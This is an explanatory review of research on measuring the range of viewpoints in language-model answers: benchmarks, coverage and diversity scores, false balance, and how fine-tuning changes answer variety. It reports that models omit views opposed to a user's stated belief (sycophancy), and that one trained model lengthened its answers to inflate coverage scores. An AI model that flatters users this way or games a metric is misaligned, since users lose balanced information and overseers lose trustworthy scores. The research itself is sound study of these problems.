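The researchers also asked models whether a paragraph was mostly for or against a claim. GPT-4o did best, with 76.4% correct, compared with 85.6% for people. In 20 of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, the writer conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. This matters for coverage because answers that present many sides contain many concessions. All 12 models are much weaker than current ones, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

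### Value lists written by a language model

A language model can write the reference set for thousands of questions. *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023) introduced ValuePrism, a collection of about 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 wrote for short descriptions of situations, with human checks on their quality. The entries for telling a friend a white lie might include honesty, kindness and the friend's right to the truth.

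These entries are considerations rather than verdicts. Two people can both value honesty and kindness and still disagree about the lie, so an answer could mention every entry without making clear that anyone thinks the lie is wrong. Human checking also improves validity more than completeness, because it is easier to reject a bad entry than to notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues warn that, despite the checks, the collection may lean towards the values of majority groups.

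They also found that only 48.0% of their samples were free of duplicates. They raised this to 90.8% by filtering out similar entries, having language models vote on the remaining duplicates, and adding new entries where a situation had fewer than five. Some overlap remained, and their similarity model often matched several sentences of an answer to the same entry because the sentences and the entry shared words with the question or used the same stock moral phrases. Fu and colleagues dealt with this by masking common words from the question and accepting a match only if the sentence and the entry were each other's best match. They then removed both from further matching.

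For the final scores, Fu and colleagues used an entailment model and reported both the average probability of entailment and the share of examples with a probability above 0.33. Entailment models usually divide their probability among three outcomes (the text implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither), so 0.33 is about what a model would assign with no information. This low threshold makes the differences between systems look larger. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.2% and their own trained version of Qwen3-8B averaged 47.2%, a gap of 8 points. The shares above the threshold were 52.4% and 78.1%, a gap of nearly 26 points.

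The order of these two systems reverses on Fu and colleagues' modified version of OvertonBench, where the trained Qwen3-8B scores 0.428, just below GPT-5.4. This is probably because Qwen3-8B was trained on data derived from ValuePrism, which gave it an advantage on the first test. A high score on one reference set is therefore weak evidence of coverage in general.

Length can also distort a score, particularly one that measures coverage but not validity. When Fu and colleagues trained a smaller model without a reward for keeping its perspectives distinct, its answers kept getting longer, which they interpret as a way of inflating coverage.

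### Opinions from Reddit

Other researchers start from what people have written. An early example, the 2024 benchmark DebateQA, pairs each debatable question with several human-annotated partial answers, each taking one perspective. It scores how fully a response covers these perspectives and, separately, whether the response acknowledges that the question is disputed.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compares model responses with opinions from Reddit comments. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 threads from three communities, which discuss economics, politics and whether someone behaved badly in a personal quarrel. Its scoring method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into atomic opinions, clusters them, and uses a language model to summarize each cluster. These summaries form the reference set. An LLM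 judge decides which of them a response expresses, and the researchers calculate coverage and validity from the judge's decisions.

In their coverage experiment, Mundada and colleagues ask the model for a specific number of possible opinions, such as ten, in a single response. The result shows how much of the range of opinions a model can produce on request, which is probably more than it would include in an ordinary answer.

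The paper went through public review before ACL, a language-processing conference, accepted it. One reviewer pointed out that Reddit users are disproportionately male and politically skewed. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit and noted that the method would work with other sources. Because of this skew, the reference set can lack a view that is common elsewhere but rare on Reddit, and a model that includes that view gains no coverage and loses validity.

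The same reviewer objected that a view from a handful of comments counted almost as much as a popular one. The researchers replied that Overton pluralism, as usually defined, does not depend on how common a view is. They are right, but an unweighted score still needs a rule for how many comments are enough to count as a view, much as OvertonBench needs a rule for how many participants are enough.

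Another reviewer wanted evidence that the clusters were distinct and that the judge's matches were correct. Mundada and colleagues reported that annotators preferred their clusters to those of a leading alternative method 65.5% of the time. This shows that their clusters are better than the alternative's, but not that they are free of duplicates. Two people also checked 100 of the judge's decisions, balanced between matches and non-matches. The judge's decisions agreed with theirs 80% of the time, and most of its mistakes were false matches between opinions that shared only a topic.

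The researchers argue that this leniency does not affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That may be roughly true, but a model that writes vague opinions would presumably gain more from a lenient judge than one that writes precise ones. The leniency could also have a large effect on the scores themselves. If the judge had called 50 of the 100 pairs matches, and all 20 disagreements were false matches, then 40% of its matches would be wrong.

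The reviewer also asked whether people would perceive answers with higher PluralEval scores as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that annotators would first have to know the whole range of opinion, which is difficult to arrange. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each participant only about their own view. Running both methods on the same questions would be a good test of PluralEval, but nobody seems to have done it.

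### When the user has already stated a belief

PluralEval's main finding is about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. When the question included a statement of the user's own belief, the models covered fewer of the crowd's opinions, and the ones they left out were opposed to the user's. PluralEval tested this on threads with many contradictory opinions, because other threads would have had few opposing views to leave out.

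Models were also less accurate at identifying the more popular opinion when the user stated a belief. Mundada and colleagues showed models two opinion clusters from a thread and asked which had more votes. One reviewer worried that some pairs might be nearly tied, so the researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on random pairs from the personal quarrels that were at least ten votes apart. It chose correctly 77.4% of the time when the question was neutral and 71.2% when it included a belief. The drop of about six points is modest, but it means that users who state their view when asking whether most people agree with them get a less reliable answer.

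The loss of coverage is worth taking seriously even with a lenient judge. The same judge scores the answers with and without the stated belief, so its errors should partly cancel out. The cause of the loss is less certain. Mundada and colleagues attribute it to training on human preferences, but they did not compare models before and after that training. A reviewer suggested this comparison, which they left for future work.

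This finding also exposes a weakness in scores based on neutral questions. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model can be pluralistic on average without being pluralistic towards any particular user. A model that always agrees with the user would match the spread of opinion among its users exactly, but none of them would hear a view other than their own. A benchmark can't detect this if its questions never mention the user's opinion.

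### Topics and whole perspectives

An answer could also include all the right pieces of opinion without combining them as people do. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, looked for this in book reviews. They had five fairly small models write reviews of 100 books and compared these with human reviews posted on Goodreads in 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have written them.

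For each book, the paper split 1,000 human reviews into sentences and converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It grouped sentences with similar embeddings into clusters and treated each cluster as a topic. It then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each topic, and sorted reviews with a similar mix of topics into five groups, called perspectives. For example, a review that discusses prose and character might fall into a different group from one that only discusses whether the plot makes sense. A topic or perspective counts as covered if at least one AI review belongs to it.

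| Model | Topics, plain prompt | Topics, personas | Perspectives, plain prompt | Perspectives, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 97.9% | 28.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 92.2% | 31.7% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7% | 75.6% | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3% | 69.1% | 38.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 65.5% | 35.9% | 50.4% |

Other human reviews of the same books covered 97.6% of the perspectives. When given personas, Gemini mentioned nearly every topic that people did, but its reviews typically fell into only one or two of the five groups. Majer and colleagues conclude that the variety is superficial. A lack of human reviews in the training data probably doesn't explain this, at least for the OLMo models, because the researchers estimate that a web collection used to train them contained about 150,000 Goodreads reviews.

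The gap between topics and perspectives may be partly an artefact of review length. With personas, the models' ranking by perspectives is the exact reverse of their ranking by topics, which would be odd if both measured breadth of opinion. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the share of a review given to each topic, but they used sentence counts, so a long review and a short one with the same balance of topics look different. A model that always writes long reviews would cover many topics but still land in the same group every time. Repeating the analysis with shares instead of counts would show whether length explains the gap.

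The topics are fairly coherent. Given four sentences from one topic and one from another, GPT-4.1 picked out the odd one between 72.4% and 94.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But some topics mixed praise and criticism of the same thing, so a model might cover a topic without expressing the opinion most people held about it.

### Diversity scores that need no reference set

Many studies skip the reference set and measure only how much a model's outputs differ from one another. They usually start from the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Yao uses three such measures. For n opinions with embeddings e₁ to eₙ,

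mean pairwise distance = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs

cluster count = the number of groups left after merging similar opinions

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For the cluster count, Yao keeps merging groups until no two have an average similarity of at least 0.65. In the Vendi score, the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after each entry is divided by n. They add up to 1 and show how the variety is spread over independent directions. The score can be read as an effective number of distinct opinions. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), it equals 1 if all outputs are identical and n if they are all unrelated.

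The Vendi score detects repetition that an average can hide, which is why *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers it to mean pairwise distance. Suppose a model gives four opinions that are really two unrelated opinions stated twice. Their mean pairwise distance is 0.67, the same as for four different opinions with a similarity of 1/3 between each pair. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the first set and 3.5 for the second. But like the cluster count, the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of opinions, so Yao compares samples of equal size.

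None of these measures shows whether anyone holds the opinions. The reference set in the first worked example of coverage contained five views on assisted death. One model states four of them. Another states only the right to choose, then adds that hospitals waste money, that doctors are overpaid and that funerals should be cheaper. The first model's opinions are all about the same question, so their assumed similarity is 0.6 for each pair. The second model's opinions are less alike, with an assumed similarity of 0.2 for each pair.

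| Measure | Four views from the reference set | One view and three stray remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cluster count | 4 | 4 |
| Vendi score | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The second model looks at least as diverse as the first on every measure that lacks a reference set, although it covers a quarter as many of the views. Embeddings add to the problem because sentences about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when they disagree. "Assisted death is always wrong" and "assisted death is never wrong" may score as similar, while a change of subject counts as variety.

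The book reviews show that dispersion and coverage need not move together, although the doubts about length apply here too. Gemini's reviews with personas had an average similarity of 0.30, the same as the human reviews, so by that measure they were just as diverse, but they covered 33.8% of the perspectives. OLMo 2 1B, at a high temperature (a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random), had less varied reviews, with a similarity of 0.38, but covered 51.6%.

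Using several of these measures doesn't solve the problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes that the Vendi score and the average distance are calculated from the same similarities, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds a classifier trained to judge whether two responses to a prompt are meaningfully distinct. The classifier may be better at ignoring differences in wording, but it still doesn't compare the responses with human opinions.

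Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, also use embeddings, but they again compare model outputs with human responses. They count a human response as covered if some model output is close enough to it, and a model output as valid if it is close enough to some human response. In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model's outputs are lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. These outputs cover three of the four human responses, and two of the three outputs are valid.

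The two numbers together show what extra variety achieves. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature of five models from 0.3 to 1.0 in a task that asked for new uses for objects. Average coverage rose from 0.21 to 0.50, while the share of outputs within the human range fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The added variety was mostly useful here, though a second group of people, the same size as each model's sample, covered 0.89. These were creative tasks, and a strange use for an object does less harm than a moral position that nobody holds.

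## Deciding which views a score should count

Every coverage score depends on a reference set of views, so whoever chooses those views largely determines the score. Survey votes and forum comments show which opinions people hold, but Overton pluralism covers only the reasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues therefore proposed a second step to remove unreasonable opinions by polling people about them, requiring a minimum level of support, or applying a top-down filter. Poole-Dayan and colleagues skip this step and count every cluster their algorithm finds. Mundada and colleagues take their reference views from what Reddit users wrote.

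*POW* (2025) explains that "Overton window", as originally used in politics, refers to what is socially acceptable to express. The term doesn't help settle which views belong on the list, since an acceptable idea can be false and a well-supported one can cause outrage.

### When evidence and agreement conflict

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it is supported by either suggestive evidence or wide agreement, and an answer can have one without the other.

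Popular false beliefs pass only the agreement test. For example, many people evidently think climate scientists are much more divided than they are over whether humans are causing global warming. About 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are, but the public's estimates of that figure average between 57% and 67%, according to Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*.

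Sorensen and colleagues introduce the Overton window for questions without an established correct answer, so one could argue that this question has a correct answer and therefore no window. But their definition of a reasonable answer makes no exception for popular beliefs that the evidence contradicts, and evidence is often strong without being conclusive. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing questions that facts alone cannot resolve. Even so, opinions on such questions often include factual claims, such as that stricter gun laws would reduce violence.

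Some well-argued views have the opposite problem. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He reasons that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone exists to miss it. Philosophers have written many replies to this argument, but very few people accept its conclusion. The view is relevant to anyone who asks a chatbot whether having children is wrong. It also passes the evidence test if arguments count as evidence, and they must count if any moral view is to pass.

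If 1% of the public holds a view, a survey of 60 randomly chosen people, roughly the number who answered each OvertonBench question, has a 55% chance of including nobody who holds it (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

### Equal weights, public support and expert judgement

Researchers also have to decide how much each view on the list should count. One argument for equal weights is that people read a many-sided answer to learn about positions they haven't considered, and a minority position is more likely to be new to them. Another is that a view's popularity is weak evidence of how good the arguments for it are.

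The main objection to equal weights is that they make the score depend on how the researcher divides opinion. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access for cars. Suppose one answer sets out the first and third views, and another discusses only exemptions for disabled drivers, deliveries and residents. A researcher could count the exemptions as one view with 30% support or as three views with 10% each.

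| Scoring rule | Broad expansion and current access | Exemptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, exemptions as one view | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Equal weights, exemptions as three views | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weights by public support, either list | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Splitting one view reverses the ranking of the two answers if all views have equal weight, but changes nothing if views are weighted by public support. This is a good argument for weighting by support. Another is that omitting a common view leaves more people unrepresented.

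But weighting by support rewards one-sided answers. On a question that splits the public 70 to 30, an answer that gives only the majority view scores 0.7, and the same strategy would beat seven of the eight models on OvertonBench. The choice between these weightings is therefore moral as well as technical. Wu and Bodhwani note that protecting minorities, matching the frequency of opinions and helping the worst-served group could each justify a different rule.

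A third option is to use experts or an evidence review to decide what goes on the list. This would keep out popular falsehoods and let in strong arguments that few people have heard. Sorensen and colleagues warn that expert annotation may be hard to scale. A more serious problem is that moral questions have no agreed experts, so whoever appoints the panel may decide the outcome. *Justice After Identity* (2026) lists average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, fundamental rights and the interests of the most vulnerable as possible standards for a model. People who disagree about assisted death will often disagree about which of these standards should apply.

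A narrower filter avoids much of this difficulty. Experts could check only the factual claims within each view, not the value judgements. One view on assisted death is that the law should forbid it because sick and disabled people would be pressured into it. Researchers can study how often this happens where assisted death is legal, but their findings can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

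### Can popularity make a moral view reasonable?

The political philosopher John Rawls would have said that a view doesn't become reasonable just by gaining supporters. In *Political Liberalism*, he distinguished reasonable disagreement from disagreement in general. He argued that careful and sincere people can disagree because the evidence is complex, because they weigh the same considerations differently, and because they have had different experiences. He also expected reasonable people to offer one another fair terms as free and equal citizens. Most free people in a slave-owning society might approve of slavery, but on Rawls's account their approval doesn't make it reasonable, because slavery denies other people equal standing.

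Sorensen and colleagues cite Rawls among the theorists who praised political pluralism, but their agreement test is more permissive than his. Their test would count the defence of slavery as reasonable in that society unless someone imposed a restriction from above.

The best argument for the agreement test is that anyone can check a poll. Rawls's test requires judgement, and researchers may mistake their own politics for reasonableness. In Pew's survey, 35% of Americans called assisted death morally wrong. A researcher who regarded that view as religious interference with patients' rights might leave it out, and the benchmark would then penalise models for including it.

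Wide support for a view is also some evidence that thoughtful people can arrive at it, so it seems sensible to include widely held moral views by default and exclude one only for a stated reason, such as that it denies some people equal standing. An answer can still report that an excluded view is common without presenting it as defensible, though current coverage scores don't reflect this distinction.

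*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* draws a different lesson from Rawls and other pluralist philosophers, which is that deliberation should make real conflicts of value visible. It points out that people with different values disagree partly about which facts matter, so more facts won't always resolve their dispute. It argues that making these conflicts visible depends on how a conversation proceeds, which a score for the range of a model's outputs can't measure.

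### What false balance does to readers

Presenting a view that shouldn't be on the list can mislead readers. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* describes false balance as presenting opposing sides as if they had comparable epistemic standing when they do not. Most of the experiments below measure what readers come to believe about experts.

Cook and colleagues showed Americans a mock news article that presented scientists who accept human-caused warming, followed by scientists who reject it. Some participants first read that 97% of climate scientists agree, some read a warning about how the tobacco industry had staged a fake scientific debate, and some read both. A control group saw none of these texts. All 714 participants then estimated the level of agreement among climate scientists.

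| What participants read | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 68.9% |
| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Consensus figure, then balanced article | 86.1% |
| Warning, then balanced article | 70.0% |
| Consensus figure and warning, then balanced article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered estimates by about five points, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and did not significantly affect participants' own acceptance of climate change. Stating the consensus had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

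A statement of the evidence can also work after readers have seen a contrarian view. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change in which contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement, even alongside a mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. Participants who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the experts'. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers suggest that such a statement lets journalists include fringe voices, if they consider that important, without making a consensus look controversial.

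Giving people exact figures may not remove the distortion completely. In one experiment in Koehler (2016), *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, all 393 participants saw what percentage of a panel of economists agreed with a statement, and some also read one comment from each side. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. For statements with this kind of consensus, people who read the two comments thought the economists agreed less, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide policy. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided.

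Koehler's results are compatible with the other two studies because he measured how much opposing comments distort judgements when everyone has the figures, while Cook and colleagues and Imundo and Rapp measured how much consensus information helps people who would otherwise lack it. The information can help a great deal and still leave some distortion. In Koehler's three similar experiments with film reviews, the effect was 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two, and 0.59 in the one where participants had to rate each review excerpt first. A chatbot answer consists mostly of arguments readers are meant to think about, so the distortion could be at the larger end of this range.

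Giving the better-supported side more speakers doesn't seem to be enough. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports experiments in which 887 people, mostly German students, watched mock television discussions about vaccination against an invented disease. The discussions had either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. The researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the denier reduced the harm to viewers' attitudes, even when all the guests spoke. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand helped slightly. Both kinds of discussion had the same number of arguments, so the experiments don't show the effect of giving one side more arguments. They do suggest that an AI answer should state the balance of evidence rather than leave readers to infer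 it from the number of sources on each side.

Language models may not be especially prone to false balance by default. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether several models resort to false balance when users are sceptical of established science, and found that it was not the main way they failed. Training a model to maximise coverage could still introduce the problem.

### From facts to values

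*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) notes that balance suits questions of opinion with no objectively correct answer but misleads when journalists apply it to verifiable facts. The experiments on climate change and vaccination concern the second case. Researchers in the climate experiments could compare readers' impressions with a known level of expert agreement, but no equivalent figure could show which side is right about assisted death.

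Readers of a moral answer that presents many views could still misjudge how many people hold each one. None of these experiments tested that, but the same mechanism could plausibly operate. Stating the support for each view, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, would probably help. But it could also sway readers toward the majority view, since Schmid and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to align their judgements with the majority's. This is less of a problem in science. Deferring to climate scientists about the climate is usually sensible, but learning that 70% of the public approves of something gives a reader much less reason to change a moral judgement. A chatbot could reduce this pressure by presenting the figure as a fact about public opinion and keeping it separate from the arguments.

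Coverage scores also don't measure how much space each side gets. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models recommended one of two actions in medical cases where values conflict. Their explanations averaged 0.86 for covering the values on both sides but 0.61 for balance of emphasis, which suggests they wrote more about the values that favoured their own recommendation. The paper counts this as Overton pluralism, although the models consistently picked one side after discussing both.

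### Why coverage alone rewards long answers

Adding a view to an answer can raise its coverage but never lower it, so a system optimized only for coverage should include every view it can generate.

Suppose a reference set has ten views and an answer gives four of them and no others. The answer's coverage is 0.4 and its validity is 1.0. If the model then adds six guesses, one of which is on the list, coverage rises to 0.5, validity falls to 0.5, and the answer becomes about two and a half times as long. The harmonic mean of coverage and validity, a standard way to combine them, falls from 0.57 to 0.50, so using it as the score discourages these guesses.

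Equal weights create a strong incentive to include marginal views. Once an answer has stated the common positions, only rare ones can raise its score, and each adds as much as the most popular view did. If views are weighted by support instead, a view held by 1% of people adds only 0.01. The OvertonScore partly guards against this incentive because participants rate whole answers and may feel less represented by one that buries their view among many others.

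Validity can also penalize real views that are missing from the reference data, such as those that are rare on Reddit. If nobody in a survey of 60 people shares Benatar's view, an answer that explains it loses validity, just as it would for explaining an invented position. Researchers could reduce this problem by having people review unmatched views before counting them as errors.

### Reference sets for countries and groups

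Under the agreement test, whether a view is reasonable depends on whose agreement counts. In Pew's survey, 60% of white evangelical Protestants but only 5% of atheists called assisted death morally wrong. If a researcher required 10% support, this view would count as reasonable among the evangelicals but not among the atheists.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose participants all lived in the United States, say readers should treat OvertonBench scores as "situated measures, not universal truths". They hope to extend the benchmark to other languages and populations. Wu and Bodhwani suggest giving each group its own reference set, but none of the four eligible studies in their survey of research up to October 2026 measured Overton pluralism by country or subgroup.

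Sample size is one obstacle. A group that makes up 5% of the population would have about three members among the 60 people who answered each OvertonBench question, far too few to show the range of opinion within the group. A researcher would have to recruit more people from each group.

It is also unclear which window an assistant should use. A local window would include positions that matter to the user's community and might be missing from an American list, but it could also exclude the views a dissenter most needs to find. Where nearly everyone condemns same-sex relationships, the agreement test might exclude the view that they are morally acceptable, and an answer that omitted this view could still get a full score.

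Combining the windows still requires choosing which views to count. Suppose one country's window contains views 1 to 4 and another's contains views 3 to 6. An answer that gives views 1 to 4 scores 1.0 for the first country and 0.5 for the second. It scores 0.67 against all six views and 1.0 against the two that both countries share. Reporting each country's score separately would show whose views the answer leaves out, which neither combined score does.

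## Whether fine-tuning puts more viewpoints into one answer

Variety of opinion is rarely an explicit aim of fine-tuning, the further training on example answers and human preferences that turns a base model into an assistant. But in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues suggested that preference training may push models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users like many-sided answers, and called for further study. Lake and colleagues studied the question in a 2025 paper at NAACL, a language-processing conference. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers resemble one another more than its base model's do, but that each answer contains more.

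### Five answers to every question

Their main dataset, ConflictingQA, has 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics, such as whether Pluto is a planet and whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. They also picked 50 open questions from LIMA, a set of training examples drawn partly from forums such as Reddit. Examples include who the greatest woman in history is and how to manage one's time better.

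Lake and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The first was the base model, given only the question and a heading for the answer. The second was Llama 2 Chat, Meta's fine-tuned version. The third was the base model with a longer prompt, called URIAL, that asks for helpful, detailed answers and includes three example questions with human-written answers. None of the examples is about a two-sided controversy, and the instructions don't ask for several viewpoints. The researchers also ran parts of the analysis on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

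Each version answered each question five times. To compare two answers, the researchers removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and divided the number of stems found in both answers by the number found in either. The table gives the averages for ConflictingQA.

| Version | Similarity between answers | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 |
| Llama 2 base with URIAL prompt | 0.23 | 203 |
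| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 |
| Mistral base | 0.17 | 103 |
| Mistral Instruct (fine-tuned) | 0.35 | 178 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 |

On the 50 open questions, Llama 2's similarity rose from 0.11 to 0.34 after fine-tuning, and its answers grew from 149 words to 552. The researchers limited every answer to 768 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 580 words, which probably cut short some of the chat model's longest answers.

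### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

GPT-4 then labelled the stance of 2,170 answers from each version of Llama 2 to the 434 controversies. It labelled most of the base model's answers "yes" or "no" and relatively few "both", but it labelled most of the chat model's answers "both". Lake and colleagues chart the shares but do not print the figures.

The chat model was also more consistent, as measured by the entropy of the labels on five answers to the same question. Entropy is 0 when all five labels match and rises as the labels spread out. Three "yes" answers and two "no" answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while five "both" answers have 0.

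Lake and colleagues describe the change as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. "Distributional" is a loose term here, because they didn't compare the base model's answers with any population's opinions. Fine-tuning made the answers less varied, but the lost variety may never have matched public opinion. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), further training seemed to improve models' estimates of how opinion is distributed while narrowing their outputs.

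The label "both" is also very coarse. GPT-4 was instructed to use it when an answer gives information from both the positive and the negative perspective, with no minimum for either. Llama 2 Chat spends several paragraphs explaining why Pluto is not a planet and then mentions that some astronomers disagree. A judge could label that answer "no" or "both". When asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, the chat model first says that it does and later concludes that it doesn't necessarily. A judge could defend "both" here too, although the answer contradicts itself rather than describing two camps.

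An answer labeled "both" can still have low coverage when a question has more than two reasonable positions. The earlier reference set for assisted death had five views. An answer that gave only the absolute prohibition and the right to choose would cover two of the five, a coverage of 0.4, but would get the same "both" label as an answer that gave all five.

Some of the questions shouldn't get a two-sided answer. Presenting dinosaurs on Noah's ark as a serious possibility would be false balance, but it would get the same stance label as fair treatment of a real dispute. GPT-4's ratings of factual accuracy are somewhat reassuring, since they rose from 2.30 out of 5 for the base model to 4.26 for the chat model.

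However, the same judge, GPT-4, rated quality, labelled stances and assessed what was missing from the answers. Lake and colleagues reviewed a small number of its judgements and generally agreed with its rankings, but they report no accuracy figure for the stance labels. They argue that known biases in such judges shouldn't matter when comparing similar systems under a fixed procedure. But a 37-word answer and a 412-word answer are not very similar, and the longer one gives the judge many more chances to find a sentence supporting the other side.

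### What the chat answers leave out

Lake and colleagues next asked whether the chat model drops useful information. They compared each chat answer with each of five base answers to the same question, using the word-stem measure to calculate overlap. GPT-4 also rated, on a five-point scale, how much of the base answer's information was missing from the chat answer, and separately rated how helpful each base answer was.

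Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly overlapped with the chat answer. The researchers conclude that quality control and gathering information into one answer largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

The word-stem measure is weak evidence for this. One of the base model's answers about Pluto is only that Pluto is not a planet. The chat answer includes the same point, but the overlap is 0.02 because it has so many other words. Very short answers will therefore tend to have low overlap, and they will also tend to be rated less helpful, whether or not the chat model left anything out. GPT-4's rating of missing information doesn't have this problem.

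Another problem with both measures is that the helpfulness rating applies to the whole base answer, not to the missing part. A blunt one-sentence statement of a minority view would probably be rated unhelpful, so its omission would look like quality control. A helpful answer could also contain just one missing view among many points that the chat model did include. The results that Lake and colleagues plot come from the 50 open questions. Leaving out one of many good answers about managing time is rather different from suppressing a side in a moral dispute. The researchers found no sign that fine-tuning systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn readers not to assume the same in high-stakes settings.

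*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tests the quality-control explanation on Olmo 3 7B, a recent model with publicly released base and intermediate versions. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers compared the loss of variety among all outputs with the loss among correct outputs only. If fine-tuning only removed errors, the correct outputs would stay as varied as before. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct outputs, so quality control explained little of it. The figure was 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for one coding test. The researchers conclude that the quality-control explanation and the worry about lost diversity are both right, in proportions that depend on the task. Their method needs an answer key, so it can't measure the proportion for contested questions.

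### Drawing the same answers from the base model

If the chat model only selects and combines what the base model already contains, a good enough prompt should get similar answers from the base model. Lake and colleagues tested this with a series of prompts. For each question, they took one chat answer, generated five base answers, and recorded how similar the closest one was to the chat answer. These are the average similarity scores on ConflictingQA, with each base model compared with its own fine-tuned version.

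| What the prompt contained besides the question | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Three fixed examples with human-written answers | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The same examples with the fine-tuned model's answers | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Three similar questions with the fine-tuned model's answers | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fixed examples, plus a summary of the fine-tuned model's answer to this question | 0.31 | 0.35 |
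| *For comparison: similarity among the fine-tuned model's own answers* | 0.36 | 0.35 |

On the open questions, the best Llama 2 prompt reached 0.33, compared with 0.34 for the chat model's own answers. Lake and colleagues argue that the base model can already produce answers like the chat model's, which they take as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. This is the idea that a model learns nearly all its abilities in its initial training and that fine-tuning mostly selects a style of response.

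The comparison somewhat favors the base model because it matches the closest of five base answers against the average similarity among chat answers. With the summary prompt, the average Llama 2 base answer had a similarity of 0.25, which makes the gap to the chat model 0.11 rather than 0.05. For Mistral, the average was 0.29, a gap of 0.06. The closest answer is the right measure of whether some base answers come close, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but the average better reflects what a user gets from asking the base model once.

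The summary also gave the base model the content it needed. GPT-4 wrote two or three sentences containing all the important information in the chat model's answer, and the base model then expanded them. This shows that a base model can write a many-sided answer when it is given the sides, but not that it would produce them on its own.

The other prompts are better evidence about where the viewpoints come from, because they contain nothing about how to answer the question at hand. They account for most of the improvement, raising Llama 2 from 0.11 to 0.27. Three randomly chosen questions worked as well as three similar ones, which suggests that the examples mainly teach the model to write long, structured answers. Much of the same material seems to appear once the model writes this way.

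Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found something similar in newer base models, although they studied metaphors rather than opinions. When they asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to complete a metaphor about time, it compared time to things ranging from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. This opening also made the metaphors from the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 more uniform.

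They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with a single extra example per topic. If the example used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of outputs. If it used an odd one, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn to use it. Five to seven copies of the odd example were enough for the model to learn the comparison.

Nobody has shown that viewpoints behave like metaphors, but if they do, fine-tuning would easily amplify a view that the base model often expresses and would need more effort to add a rare one. Lake and colleagues say their analysis can't reveal views that the base model lacks, and they consider those gaps a crucial source of missing cross-cultural perspectives.

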